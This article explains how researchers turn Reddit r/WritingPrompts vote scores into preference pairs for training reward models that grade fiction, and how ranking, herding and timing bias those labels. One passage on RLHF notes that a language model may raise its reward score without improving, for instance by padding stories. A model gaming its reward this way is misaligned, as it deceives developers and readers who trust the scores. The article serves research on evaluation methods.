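# Online community votes as training data for models that judge creative writing

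## Votes, preference pairs and reward models

Sites where people post fiction usually let readers vote for the stories they like and show the counts publicly. Since at least 2022, AI researchers have used these counts to teach language models to tell better stories from worse ones. A researcher takes two stories, labels the one with more votes "better", and repeats this for tens of thousands of pairs. A model then learns to predict the label from the text alone, so it can grade stories that nobody has voted on, including those written by other models. Much of this work uses stories from a single Reddit forum, r/WritingPrompts.

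### How r/WritingPrompts works

Reddit consists of user-run forums called subreddits, each with its own subject and rules. On r/WritingPrompts, one user posts a premise, called a prompt, and others reply with stories. A prompt can be as short as "The Mage, the Warrior, and the Priest", an example from *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (Fan, Lewis and Dauphin, 2018). For that paper, the researchers downloaded three years of the forum and kept 303,358 stories. Prompts averaged 28 words and stories 734. The forum's rules at the time asked for stories of at least 30 words, without general profanity, that took inspiration from the prompt but didn't have to meet all its requirements. The forum has grown a good deal since then. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of story comparisons, reports 18.9 million subscribers and more than a million stories.

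Several writers can reply to the same prompt, and readers see their replies on one page. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as ordinary online activity gets.

Each story is posted as a comment under the prompt, and Reddit users can vote any comment up or down. Each user has one vote per item and can change it later. The vote score is the number a site shows for a story; on Reddit it equals upvotes minus downvotes. *What Is Reddit?*, an online introduction to the site, gives the example of 12 upvotes and 4 downvotes, for a score of 8. Eight upvotes and no downvotes would give the same score, as would 500 upvotes and 492 downvotes, so the score alone doesn't show whether a few people liked a story or many people disagreed about it. By default, Reddit puts the highest-scoring comments at the top. Other fiction sites count votes differently (Archive of Our Own, a fan-fiction archive,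 has "kudos" but no negative equivalent), but the method that follows needs only one number per story.

### From a score to a reward model

A preference pair is two stories, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". When votes supply the labels, the story with the higher score is the chosen one. The labels usually don't record the scores themselves, so two replies to one prompt with scores of 340 and 25 would be labelled the same way as a pair with scores of 60 and 40. Discarding the size of the gap is common well beyond fiction, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The developers of Llama 2, a language model, did use the strength of each preference in training, but they dropped the idea with Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk.

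Researchers normally take both stories from the same prompt. A popular prompt brings more readers to every story written for it, so comparing stories across prompts would partly measure the prompt's popularity. *UniCreative* (2026), which trains models for creative writing, argues for comparing texts instead of grading them, because an "8/10" is ambiguous without a fixed reference, while a choice between two texts is more stable and depends less on how hard the prompt was.

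A reward model learns from preference pairs to predict which text people prefer. The standard version takes a prompt and one text and returns a single number, which is higher for texts that people are more likely to choose. To build it, developers take an existing language model, add a small layer that converts its internal state after the last word into that number, and train it on the pairs. Here, "vote-trained model" means a reward model whose labels came from community votes.

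The simplest use of a reward model is to rank existing stories. Best-of-N sampling is similar: a language model writes N drafts, and the reward model selects the one to keep. Fein and colleagues ranked machine-written drafts this way, 64 for each of 40 prompts.

The most ambitious use of a reward model is to train a language model to write. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes a text, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring texts become more likely. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective" and warns of over-optimization, in which the language model raises its score without getting better at what people wanted. A reward model that gives slightly higher scores to long stories might do little harm when ranking human work, but a language model trained against it for thousands of rounds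 could learn to pad its stories.

### Why researchers turn to votes

A program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem or run code against tests. No similar check exists for a short story, since two writers can take the same prompt in opposite directions and both succeed. Older automatic measures from translation and summarization count the word sequences that a text shares with a reference text. Fan and colleagues rejected these measures for fiction because they wanted viable new stories, which have no reason to share phrases with someone else's.

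Fein and colleagues consider expert readers with a structured scoring guide reliable, but too expensive at the scale on which models produce text. The reward model for writing in *RLMR* (2025), for example, learned from 200,000 samples, each with a human choice between two responses. If those had been pairs of average-length r/WritingPrompts stories, one person reading at 250 words a minute would have needed roughly six minutes per pair and close to 20,000 hours for the set, just to read them. The forum's readers have already done this kind of reading, unpaid and for their own reasons. With over a million stories to choose from, a researcher can also discard most of the data and keep only the pairs where the votes look informative.

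Votes can also shape a model without a reward model. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) ranked r/WritingPrompts replies by score and kept high-scoring ones as examples of good writing, including 25,000 for training. During reinforcement learning, the same project prompted Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to choose between stories. This kind of off-the-shelf judge, a general language model with no training on story preferences, is the main alternative to a vote-trained model.

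### What a vote stands for

The method depends on the assumption that readers prefer the higher-voted of two stories. Chen, Vo and colleagues (2022) made this assumption openly in *StoryER*, an early system for scoring stories. They described counting how many readers like a story as the most straightforward way to judge it, and used the upvote count as that number. This involves two inferences, from votes to liking and from liking to quality, and either could be wrong even if the other is right.

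Fein and colleagues are warier. They list the assumption as a key limitation of their work and say it is unclear what else upvotes reflect. They cite research in which people upvoted partly for personal and social reasons, such as altruism and the wish to stand out. They also note reports that Reddit's users skew male, educated and middle-aged, so any consensus in the votes is the consensus of those groups.

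It helps to keep three targets apart.

- **What gets votes.** This is recorded behavior. According to *What Is Reddit?*, an upvote indicates that a user likes the content or at least thinks others should see it, and those are already two different things. A reader can also love a story and close the page without voting.
- **What readers enjoy.** To measure this, someone has to put both stories in front of the same people and ask. A vote score comes from whoever happened to turn up, and many of them will have read one story and skipped the other.
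- **What experts judge good.** Psychologists have a procedure for this, the consensual assessment technique, under which a product counts as creative to the extent that expert raters independently agree that it is.

Expert and lay preferences can differ sharply. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports an experiment in which experts and lay judges compared passages by human authors with passages by AI. When the AI worked only from material in its prompt, 82.7% of the experts preferred the human writing, while the lay judges had no clear preference (44.0% chose the human writing). The experts talked more about the narrator's perspective and the characters' inner lives, and they rewarded precise observation. But after the researchers fine-tuned the AI by training it further on high-quality books, 62.2% of the experts and 68.9% of the lay judges preferred its writing to the human authors'.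 Lay and expert taste are therefore not opposites, but neither should be used as a substitute for the other without checking whether they agree.

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) reached a similar result by grouping readers by the text features that best explained their preferences. Literary critics fell mostly into one cluster and lay readers mostly into the other, while a group that included writing students was spread across both. The study concludes that a universal standard of good writing may be an oversimplification.

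Sources differ on how reliable expert judgments of creative writing are. In a 2004 study, Baer, Kaufman and Gentile found extremely high agreement between raters on the creativity of teenagers' essays, poems and stories. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) cites that study alongside *Perspectives on the Social Psychology of Creativity*, a 2012 article by Amabile and Pillemer that describes the consensual technique. *What is Good?* (2026) calls expert judgments of writing irreducibly subjective and notes that the usual criteria, such as clarity and complexity, conflict with each other. These views are compatible, since raters may agree easily about school stories that range from clumsy to gifted and still disagree about two accomplished ones. An expert's decision can also depend on something other than the prose. In 1975 Houghton Mifflin rejected a retyped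 copy of Jerzy Kosinski's *Steps*, a National Book Award winner, submitted under a pseudonym, even though the rejection letter expressed the editors' "admiration for writing and style".

Stories that follow writing teachers' rules are not reliably more popular. *Are some books better than others?* (2025) reports that Boyd and colleagues analyzed 60,000 works of fiction and found that works with one narrative structure were no more popular than works with another. A model trained on votes learns popularity, the first target, directly. To find out whether it has also learned anything about the other two targets, researchers have to test it with readers who did not cast the votes.

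### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from pairs to a single score per story, most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $r_c$ for the model's score for the chosen story and $r_r$ for its score for the rejected one. The probability that a reader prefers the chosen story, in the form that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a technical overview, gives for language models, is

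$$P(\text{chosen preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_c}}{e^{r_c} + e^{r_r}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}}$$

Training needs a measure of how badly the model did on each pair, called the loss. Here it is the negative natural logarithm of that probability:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(\text{chosen preferred})$$

If the model scores the chosen story 1.2 and the rejected story 0.4, the difference is 0.8, which gives a probability of 0.69 for the actual outcome and a loss of 0.37. If the votes had gone the other way, the model would have given the actual outcome a probability of only 0.31, and the loss would be 1.17. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss, which tends to raise the scores of chosen stories and lower those of rejected ones. The pressure on the scores is proportional to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second,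 so pairs that the model already gets right with confidence have little effect.

The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 0.69, so a score of 1.2 doesn't measure a story's quality on its own. If the model is trained on same-prompt pairs, adding five points to every story under one prompt wouldn't change the result for any pair, because the five points cancel. The scores are therefore safest for comparing stories that answer the same prompt.

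The formula also assumes that all stories can be placed on a single scale. If story A beats story B with probability 0.69, and B beats C with the same probability, then A must beat C with probability 0.83. The formula cannot represent a community in which horror fans and comedy fans want opposite things. A story's single score will fall somewhere between the two groups' preferences, or close to those of whichever group votes more.

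### Reading an accuracy figure

Researchers test a reward model on pairs that were not used to train it. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a study of writing preferences across cultures, states the usual rule that a prediction is correct if the chosen story gets the higher score, and that accuracy is the share of pairs predicted correctly. When the labels come from votes, this is held-out vote accuracy. The size of the difference between scores does not affect accuracy, so a correct prediction with scores of 1.2 and 1.19 counts as much as one with scores of 1.2 and 0.4.

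Random guessing between two options is right 50% of the time on average, so a model with 60% accuracy has gone only a fifth of the way from chance to a perfect score. Scores from random guessing vary more on smaller tests. They would fall between 48% and 52% about 95 times in 100 on 2,500 independent pairs, but between about 40% and 60% on 100 pairs. A model can also beat 50% without judging quality. If longer stories tend to collect more votes, always picking the longer one will do better than chance.

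Perfect accuracy is unrealistic because votes are noisy, and a second crowd of readers might reverse many close results. If the better-liked story had a 0.69 chance of winning in every pair, even a model that ranked stories by their true scores would be right only 69% of the time.

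## How a story's vote count comes about: ranking, herding and unread votes

Two stories in a preference pair, though posted under the same prompt, can differ widely in exposure, the number of readers who had the chance to see and vote on each. The first reader to open the page may find one story, while someone who opens it five hours later may find fifteen, ordered by earlier votes and with a score beside each.

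Readers reach the stories through the prompt, an ordinary Reddit post whose votes affect how high it appears in lists of posts. Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017), in *Consumers and Curators*, recorded a year of clicks and votes by 309 registered Reddit users. These users were about four times as likely to interact with the first post in a list as with the tenth. Researchers call the extra attention an item gets from its place on the page position bias. Browsing also fell sharply after the 25th post, where Reddit's default page ended. When a prompt rises in the lists, many readers come to its stories, but a story posted after this surge will miss most of them.

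### The order of the stories

On the prompt's page, readers can choose how to sort the comments. "New" puts the latest first and "top" sorts by vote score. The default, "best", usually gives an order similar to "top" but follows a different rule. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) explains that Reddit ranks each comment only against its siblings, the other comments that reply to the same thing. On r/WritingPrompts, an automatic notice (a copy survives in a dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data) allows only stories and poems as direct replies to the prompt. Stories therefore compete for position with other stories, not with the readers' remarks underneath them.

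Reddit adopted "best" in 2009. Stack Overflow (2009) quotes the explanation that Randall Munroe, the cartoonist behind *xkcd*, wrote for Reddit at the time. The rule treats the votes so far as a sample, as in an opinion poll, and ranks each comment by a cautious estimate of its true share of upvotes. The estimate is the lower end of a confidence interval. If $p$ is the observed share of upvotes, $n$ is the number of votes and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the standard formula, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

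$$\text{lower bound} = \frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} - z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Upvotes | Downvotes | Vote score | Share of upvotes | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 100% | 0.68 |
| 12 | 4 | 8 | 75% | 0.51 |
| 500 | 492 | 8 | 50% | 0.47 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 91% | 0.62 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 67% | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 0.21 |

The first three stories in the table have the same score, so "top" can't separate them, while "best" ranks the one with no downvotes first. In the next two, which are Munroe's own example, "best" puts the comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote above the one with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes, because the first will almost certainly have fewer than 20 downvotes by the time it has 40 upvotes. "Best" also gives little weight to a single upvote.

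This helps a good latecomer only if the stories above it have downvotes. For stories with none, the formula reduces to $n/(n + 3.84)$, which rises with every upvote, so "best" and "top" put them in the same order. Glenski and Weninger describe the vast majority of votes on Reddit as upvotes, and the site discourages downvoting anything that isn't spam, off-topic or otherwise improper. An early story with 80 upvotes and 4 downvotes, for example, has a bound of 0.88, and a later story with no downvotes would need 30 upvotes to pass it.

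The formula also doesn't account for people who never scrolled down far enough to see a story. Single Lunch's blog post *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019) argues that "best" fails at its main purpose of stopping the earliest comments from staying on top. Readers could get around the problem by changing the sort order, but in the logs of Glenski and colleagues, users did so on only 3% of page loads.

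Reddit also slightly adjusts the vote counts it displays, to frustrate spammers. Its administrators say the order of posts is always accurate, even where the displayed scores may not be. A difference of one or two points between stories could therefore be an artifact of this adjustment.

### Hidden scores and contest mode

Since 2013, moderators have been able to remove some of these cues by hiding a comment's score for between a minute and a day after it is posted. In *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit*, Tausczik and Cupani (2020) checked 226 forums about software and data science and found that 15% hid scores, for a median of one hour. Readers can still infer the relative scores while they are hidden by sorting comments by "best" or "top".

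Reddit's contest mode shuffles the comments, hides the scores and collapses replies, according to a Reddit notice that a user quotes in *Contest Mode*, a discussion among users of the Discourse forum software. r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their conduct, has tried it.

It is unclear which of these settings r/WritingPrompts has used, or when. The forum's automatic notice covers length (stories now need at least 100 words, up from the 30 that Fan and colleagues recorded) and civility, but not sorting. One Hugging Face dataset of the forum's comments includes each comment's text, time and score, with scores from −1,101 to about 23,100, but not how the page looked when people voted. The most sensible assumption is that the forum used Reddit's defaults, "best" order and visible scores. If researchers knew that a batch of stories had received its votes in contest mode, they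 would have good reason to trust those votes more.

### The advantage of being early

Early comments get the most votes more often than chance would predict. Max Woolf, who blogs as minimaxir (2016), analyzed 86.6 million comments from January 2015 to September 2016 and found that 17.24% of top-voted comments were also the first in their thread. Gizmodo reported from his analysis that 56% were among the first five. If timing made no difference, the first comment in a thread of 30 would be top-voted about 3% of the time.

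These figures cover Reddit as a whole, where a quick joke can get the most votes in a thread. A story of average length takes much longer to write, and the first one posted comes from someone who wrote fast, wrote short or saw the prompt early. If that makes early stories worse on average, the raw relationship between timing and votes would understate the benefit of posting first. But the fastest writers may also be regulars who know what the forum likes, which would have the opposite effect.

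A small early lead can grow, as an invented example shows. Suppose readers like two stories equally, and one in ten people who read either story upvotes it. The first story already has two upvotes when the second is posted, so it is ranked higher. Another thousand people then open the page. If 800 of them read the first story and 400 read the second, the final scores will be around 82 and 40. A researcher would label the first story "chosen" by a margin of two to one, although it differed from the second only in having a head start.

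Herding is a separate effect from the one in this example, where nobody copied anyone else's vote. It occurs when the votes already visible influence how people vote. For example, a reader who sees "82" beside a story becomes more willing to upvote it. Both effects produce lopsided scores, and researchers can't distinguish them using final scores alone. To isolate herding, they have to change the votes at random and observe how people vote afterward.

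### Experiments with a random first vote

In an experiment published in *Science* in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor randomly altered the ratings of some comments on an unnamed news-discussion site. According to MIT News, the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, with the unaltered ones serving as a comparison. A comment with an artificial upvote was 32% more likely to get an upvote from its next viewer, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. Artificial downvotes had no such lasting effect, because other users' upvotes canceled out the further downvotes they attracted.

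Because the site listed comments by recency, a fake upvote couldn't move a comment to a better position, so the experiment is unusually clear evidence of herding on the vote count itself. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) reports that the fake votes led more people to vote, but that the researchers found little sign that these votes attracted a different type of voter. At least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions.

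The 25% rise amounted to less than one vote for the average comment. The comments received 308,515 later ratings in all, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, or about three each. Comments on politics, business, and culture and society showed herding, while those on economics, IT, general news and "fun" did not. Fiction could plausibly resemble either culture or "fun". The economist Matthew Jackson asked whether subjectivity or emotional content might explain the pattern. Fiction has plenty of both, but the experiment wasn't designed to test either explanation.

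Tim Weninger's group at the University of Notre Dame ran a similar experiment on Reddit itself between September 2013 and January 2014. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015) reports the results for 93,019 posts. Every two minutes, a program picked the newest post on the site and gave it an upvote, a downvote or no vote, after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later the program recorded the final score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote. An upvote raised final scores by 11.02% on average, and a downvote lowered them by 5.15%. The median post ended on a score of 2 with or without the upvote, but the upvote made a post 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000.

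The group's second experiment is a closer match, though, because stories on r/WritingPrompts are comments. Glenski and Weninger applied the same three treatments to the newest comment on a post that was gaining popularity. Their breakdown by treatment totals 96,486 comments, although the total given elsewhere in the paper is 128,316. An upvote produced no significant rise in the average score. Tests that compare whole distributions did detect a shift, but it faded as the delay grew and was gone by one hour. A downvote cut the average score by 37.4% and the chance of reaching a score of 2,000 by 46.6%.

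The two comment experiments differ on which kind of vote matters. On the news site, people followed upvotes and corrected downvotes, but on Reddit an early upvote had little effect and an early downvote did lasting damage. As possible reasons, Glenski and Weninger point to Reddit's ranking by votes and its lack of a network of friends who might defend a comment. They also suspect that Reddit's default of showing only the top 200 comments played a part, since a single downvote could hide a new comment in a huge thread.

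That mechanism wouldn't operate under a prompt with fifteen stories, but a milder version might. A new comment starts with a score of 1, and if Reddit counts this as one upvote, its lower bound under "best" is 0.21. A second upvote would raise the bound to 0.34, while a downvote would cut it to 0.09. When several new stories sit near the bottom of a page, one vote can determine which of them the next reader reaches first. But the researchers didn't record where their comments appeared on the page, so they couldn't test how much of the damage came from lost position and how much from readers' reaction to a low score.

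Averages across Reddit may also be a poor guide to any one forum, so it would be a mistake to apply the 11% or the 37% directly to r/WritingPrompts. In the post experiment, upvotes had a significant effect in 22% of the 500 busiest subreddits and downvotes in 21.6%, with only 5.4% showing both effects.

### The same songs in parallel markets

Adding a random first vote measures only the effect of that vote. Someone has to run the same contest several times to learn whether a second crowd, starting from zero votes, would have picked the same winner.

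For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website where 14,341 participants could listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants chose without seeing what other people chose. Others entered one of several copies of the market, each showing its own running download counts. All the markets had the same songs and started with zero downloads.

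Visible counts made the results more unequal, with bigger hits and bigger flops, and less predictable, since a song could succeed in one market and fail in another. Making the counts more prominent strengthened both effects. Quality, as measured by a song's popularity among people who chose independently, still mattered. Salganik and colleagues found that top songs seldom flopped and weak ones seldom became hits, but almost any other result was possible.

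This study is probably the most relevant to stories, because it dealt with taste and participants could sample the product before choosing. If the same is true of stories, votes should be fairly reliable for comparing an excellent story with a bad one, and much less reliable for comparing two of middling quality. However, a song is easier to sample than a story. Listeners can tell within seconds whether they like a sound, but a story's ending can change the reader's opinion of everything before it. People have more reason to rely on the count when sampling is harder. On the other hand, listeners had to choose among dozens of unfamiliar titles, whereas a reader under a prompt can see the first lines of each story without clicking.

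Reddit has an accidental version of this experiment, since different users often submit the same link. Nieman Lab (2013) covered a study by Eric Gilbert in which 52% of the good links had been overlooked at first. Gilbert suggested the time of day, the wording of the post and the poster's knowledge of the community as possible reasons. Erik Martin, then Reddit's general manager, replied that it is "not necessarily bad" for a link to catch on only at the third attempt, because the site exists for its readers and not for the people who post. That is a reasonable defense of Reddit, but it doesn't solve the problem for training data, because a writer usually posts a story only once. If the first audience misses the story, its score stays low, and a dataset may record it as "rejected".

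### Votes without reading

The best-known finding of *Consumers and Curators* is that Reddit users vote on most posts without opening them. Participants installed a browser extension that logged their page loads, clicks and votes. They voted on 41,540 posts, 30,421 of them (73%) without first viewing the content or the comments. Nearly a third of the voters viewed either one first for less than 20% of their votes, and about 17% did so for at least 80%.

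The three-quarters figure covers votes on posts, which appear in lists as headlines that users can upvote without leaving the list. To vote on a story, people normally have to open the prompt's page first, where the full story is displayed, so the figure isn't evidence that three-quarters of the votes on stories are uninformed. It applies more naturally to votes on prompts, but the title of a r/WritingPrompts post is usually the prompt itself, so someone who has read only the title has read what they are voting on.

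An average story takes about three minutes to read, but a reader can upvote it after the opening paragraph, or because they recognize the writer's name. A click log can't detect this, since reading a story that is already on the screen takes no click. Detecting it would require data on scrolling or time on the page. Tausczik and Cupani note that Reddit's interface for researchers gives no information about when people vote, so public data don't help either. If partial reading is common, vote scores will overweight openings and underweight endings, which would matter a good deal for a model meant to judge whole stories.

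Non-voters outnumber careless voters. About half of the 309 participants voted in fewer than 1% of their interactions. The participants were volunteers rather than a random sample of Reddit users, and the researchers warn that a few heavy users could skew the totals. Still, most people who finish a story probably don't vote on it.

### How far scores still track quality

One reason not to dismiss the votes is that these effects are limited in size. A boost of 11% or even 25% might reverse a pair with scores of 52 and 48, but it can't explain a result of 340 to 25. This is one reason dataset builders filter for a minimum gap between scores. However, an average over all items hides the effect on the most popular ones. In the Reddit post experiment, a single upvote did nothing for the typical post but noticeably raised the odds of a score above 2,000. Position bias adds a further advantage that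 a one-vote experiment only partly captures.

Leads that rest on false popularity also tend to weaken. In *Leading the Herd astray*, the 2008 follow-up to the music experiment, Salganik and Watts gave 12,207 participants a market with the popularity ranking inverted. Most songs then lived up to their false reputations, but the ranking as a whole didn't stay inverted, partly because the very best songs recovered in the long run. In *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, Arnout van de Rijt argues more generally that when a crowd starts out favoring the inferior option, later choices usually shrink that option's lead, because people still respond to quality as well as to popularity.

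This can correct story votes only if new people keep arriving and try both options. A song market can run for weeks, but a prompt loses readers once newer posts push it down the lists, and by then many readers may never have reached the lower stories. In the technical forums Tausczik and Cupani studied, 48% of comments arrived within an hour of the post and 88% within a day. Votes may come later than comments, and stories may draw responses more slowly than programming advice, but the time for correction is probably still short.

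Tausczik and Cupani also provide a rare field test of hidden scores. They matched 34 forums that hid scores with 34 similar ones that didn't. They expected hiding scores to draw attention away from early comments and so lead to longer debates, but found little or no evidence of this. This is only weak evidence against herding, because they measured words of agreement and disagreement and the network of replies, not how votes were spread between early and late comments. Most of the forums also hid scores only briefly, and the order of the comments still showed which ones were ahead.

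A story's position on the page may well affect its vote count more than its visible score does. Glenski and Weninger describe an experiment by Kristina Lerman and Tad Hogg in which people rated the same items shown in different orders. Random order gave the least biased ratings, while ranking by popularity let small early differences produce inconsistent results. If the same holds for fiction, hiding the scores on r/WritingPrompts would reduce bias less than shuffling the stories.

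### Testing for herding among stories

None of these experiments used stories under a prompt. The most direct test would repeat the Notre Dame design on r/WritingPrompts by giving new stories a random first vote, recording each story's place on the page every few minutes, and comparing final scores. If upvoted stories gained even among those whose position hadn't changed, readers would be following the vote count. However, researchers would have to cast fake votes on the work of people who write for fun.

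In a gentler experiment, moderators could use Reddit's own settings to randomly assign each new prompt's page the normal display, hidden scores or contest mode. A difference between the normal and hidden-score pages would point to herding on the visible number, and a further difference under contest mode would mostly reflect position. Afterward, readers who had never seen the votes would read two stories from each prompt in full and pick the better one. If they agreed with the forum's votes more often under contest mode, the normal display would be distorting the labels that reward models learn from. Equal agreement in all three groups would suggest that herding and position do little harm to the labels, even if they inflate the scores. Either experiment would have to be large, since story scores are probably about as skewed as other Reddit scores, and the Notre Dame group used around 30,000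 posts per treatment to measure a change of 11%.

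## Building story pairs from vote counts

Dataset builders can't rerun a thread with the stories shuffled and the scores hidden, but they have the final scores, usually the posting times, and far more stories than they need. Most of the work is therefore deciding which pairs to discard.

An invented thread makes it easier to compare their rules. Five writers answer the same prompt, all at lengths that every recipe below accepts.

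| Story | Posted | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Hour 1 | 220 |
| B | Hour 2 | 10 |
| C | Hour 3 | 14 |
| D | Hour 5 | 60 |
| E | Hour 6 | 0 |

Five stories make ten possible pairs. If the higher-scoring story in each pair were always labeled the better one, all ten pairs would become training data, including A over D (220 to 60) and C over B (14 to 10). The two main datasets of this kind for fiction are StoryER and LitBench. StoryER's method keeps two of the ten pairs and LitBench's keeps three, with no pair in common.

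### A story collection without votes

Fan and colleagues built the best-known collection of r/WritingPrompts stories to train a model to write, so they didn't need scores, and their description of the data doesn't mention any. They removed deleted posts, announcements, comments by bots and moderators, and stories below the forum's 30-word minimum. Then they set aside 5% of the prompts to check the model during development and another 5% for final testing, which left 272,600 stories for training.

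Later projects reused the collection as a source of prompts. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024), a study of how human and machine authors portray characters, reports an average of 2.8 stories per prompt in the training portion.

### Why both stories answer the same prompt

Pairs are scarce because each prompt has only 2.8 stories on average, and researchers who use the forum's votes pair only stories written for the same prompt. A prompt with one story yields no pairs, a prompt with two yields one, and a prompt with three yields at most three. If any story could be paired with any other, the 272,600 training stories would yield about 37 billion pairs.

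Some prompts draw far more readers than others. Story D might get 60 votes on a page that 5,000 people opened, while a story for another prompt gets 30 votes on a page that 300 people opened. D would win by two to one, even though only about one in eighty visitors voted for it and one in ten voted for the other story.

The other reason is that prompts ask for different things. One prompt in LitBench reads "Make me cry in two sentences." A good reply would look thin beside an 800-word adventure written for another prompt, but the adventure would be a poor answer to this one. When both stories in a pair answer the same prompt, the prompt's popularity, genre and demands are the same for both, so a reward model can lower its loss only by using differences between the stories.

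When stories are paired within prompts, the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of stories. A prompt with $n$ stories has $n(n-1)/2$ possible pairs, so 3 stories give 3 pairs and 15 stories give 105. Unless researchers limit how many pairs they take from each prompt, a few prompts with many stories can dominate the dataset, and some of those stories will appear in it many times.

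### StoryER: hits against flops

Chen and colleagues began with 193,842 stories from before March 2020, along with their prompts, vote counts and readers' comments. In their introduction they credit the vote counts to Fan and colleagues' dataset, but a footnote links to a separate upload on Hugging Face, which is the more plausible source.

They first removed stories last updated between December 2019 and March 2020, because new stories usually have few votes whether or not they are good. They then kept only stories of 200 to 800 words. The paired stories averaged under 500 words, well below the forum's average.

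Finally, they paired stories under the same prompt when one had at least 50 votes and the other had 0 or fewer. They chose 50 after noticing that some stories with 50 or more votes can be listed on r/bestofWritingPrompts, a forum for highlights. This produced 116,971 pairs from 63,929 stories, about a third of the stories they had collected.

In the invented thread, this rule yields A over E and D over E. It excludes B and C because their scores fall between 1 and 49. It also excludes any prompt that has a hit but no flop, or a flop but no hit. The two scores in a pair are always at least 50 apart, so a few stray votes can't reverse the label. But because the pairs contain only extremes, the training data never compares a decent story with a slightly better one, a comparison the model would have to make when choosing among competent drafts.

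The pairs also overlap heavily. Chen and colleagues used 66,336 pairs for training, 27,748 for validation and 22,887 for testing. These came from 18,093 high-voted and 45,836 low-voted stories under 10,452 prompts, so the average high-voted story wins six or seven times. If they had shuffled the pairs at random, A over E might have gone into training and D over E into the test, and the model could have got the test pair right just by having learned that E loses. They avoided this by dividing the prompts, so that all of a thread's pairs went to the same set.

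It is less clear what a vote count of 0 means. Since Reddit comments normally start at 1, a story at 0 or below must have received more downvotes than upvotes from other readers. The rejected stories would then be ones that readers disliked, and a story that nobody noticed would stay at 1 and be left out of the dataset. But the rejected stories make up about 24% of everything Chen and colleagues collected, which is a lot for a site where most votes are upvotes. Their opening illustration also contrasts a story with 1,800 upvotes and one with a single upvote, which their own rule would exclude. If their source counted from 0 instead of 1, many of the rejected stories may have gone unread. Overlooked stories would be much worse training data than disliked ones, because a reward model would learn to mark down stories that nobody had judged.

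### The later-winner rule

Chen and colleagues' rules don't account for when stories were posted within a thread. E was posted five hours after A, so some of A's 220 votes probably came from people who had left before E appeared.

Stanford Human Preferences, a 2023 dataset of 385,563 comparisons between Reddit comments, introduced the rule that later researchers borrowed to deal with this. It includes a pair only if the comment with the higher score was posted later. The reasoning is that a later comment has less time to collect votes, so if it wins, readers ostensibly preferred it. If the earlier comment wins, greater visibility could explain the result. In the invented thread, D beat C despite being posted two hours later, so the rule keeps that pair. A beat D by 160 votes but was posted four hours earlier, so the rule discards that pair. The rule may remove the bias or only reduce it.

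The dataset's documentation reverses the timing rule in its list of selection criteria, which says the preferred comment was written "no later than" the other. This is almost certainly a slip for "no earlier than". The introduction gives the rule correctly, and the data field that records how many seconds after the losing comment the winner appeared is never negative. A researcher who followed the list literally would keep the pairs that the rule is meant to remove.

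The Stanford dataset contains no fiction from r/WritingPrompts. Its 18 forums cover subjects from cooking to legal advice, and its creators looked for forums where readers value answers for being helpful and where the answers have some objective basis. The forum closest to fiction is r/AskScienceFiction, where people answer questions about fictional worlds. It provides 32,945 comparisons.

Their vote thresholds are low. The post needs a score of 10, each comment needs only 2 (one upvote from another user), and there is no minimum gap between the two comments' scores. They also excluded comments by moderators, deleted users and the post's author. On the invented thread, these rules would produce the pairs C over B, D over B and D over C. The low thresholds keep many more pairs, but they also treat a comment with 3 votes as better than one with 2.

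The creators took no more than 50 comments from each post, but 50 comments can still form 1,225 pairs. They warn that a model can easily memorize comments instead of learning what readers like, because the same comment appears in many pairs. They therefore suggest capping the number of pairs per post when training models on the data, and considering using only pairs with a large ratio between the scores, such as two to one.

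### How LitBench selects its pairs

Fein and colleagues applied the later-winner rule to stories and added several filters. They prepared the training and test sets separately. The training stories came from *WritingPrompts Preferences*, a Hugging Face dataset with 265,174 posts from the forum. Each row holds one prompt and the texts, scores and posting times of its replies. The replies are not already paired, so anyone using the dataset has to decide what counts as a preference.

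For the test set, Fein and colleagues ran a Reddit search based on each post in Fan and colleagues' collection and took the top 100 results, which gave them more than 5,000 prompts. They kept only stories posted after January 2, 2023. They explain that this rules out overlap with the training stories, which are all from before 2023. The later dates also make it less likely that the language models under test had already seen the test stories in their own training data.

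Both sets then went through the same filters. The first removed every story with fewer than 10 upvotes, because small counts are noisy. In the invented thread, this removes E, which was in both of StoryER's pairs. So at least a few people liked even the losing stories in LitBench, although many of these have close to 10 upvotes. Training on LitBench therefore gives a model no direct evidence of what readers ignored or disliked.

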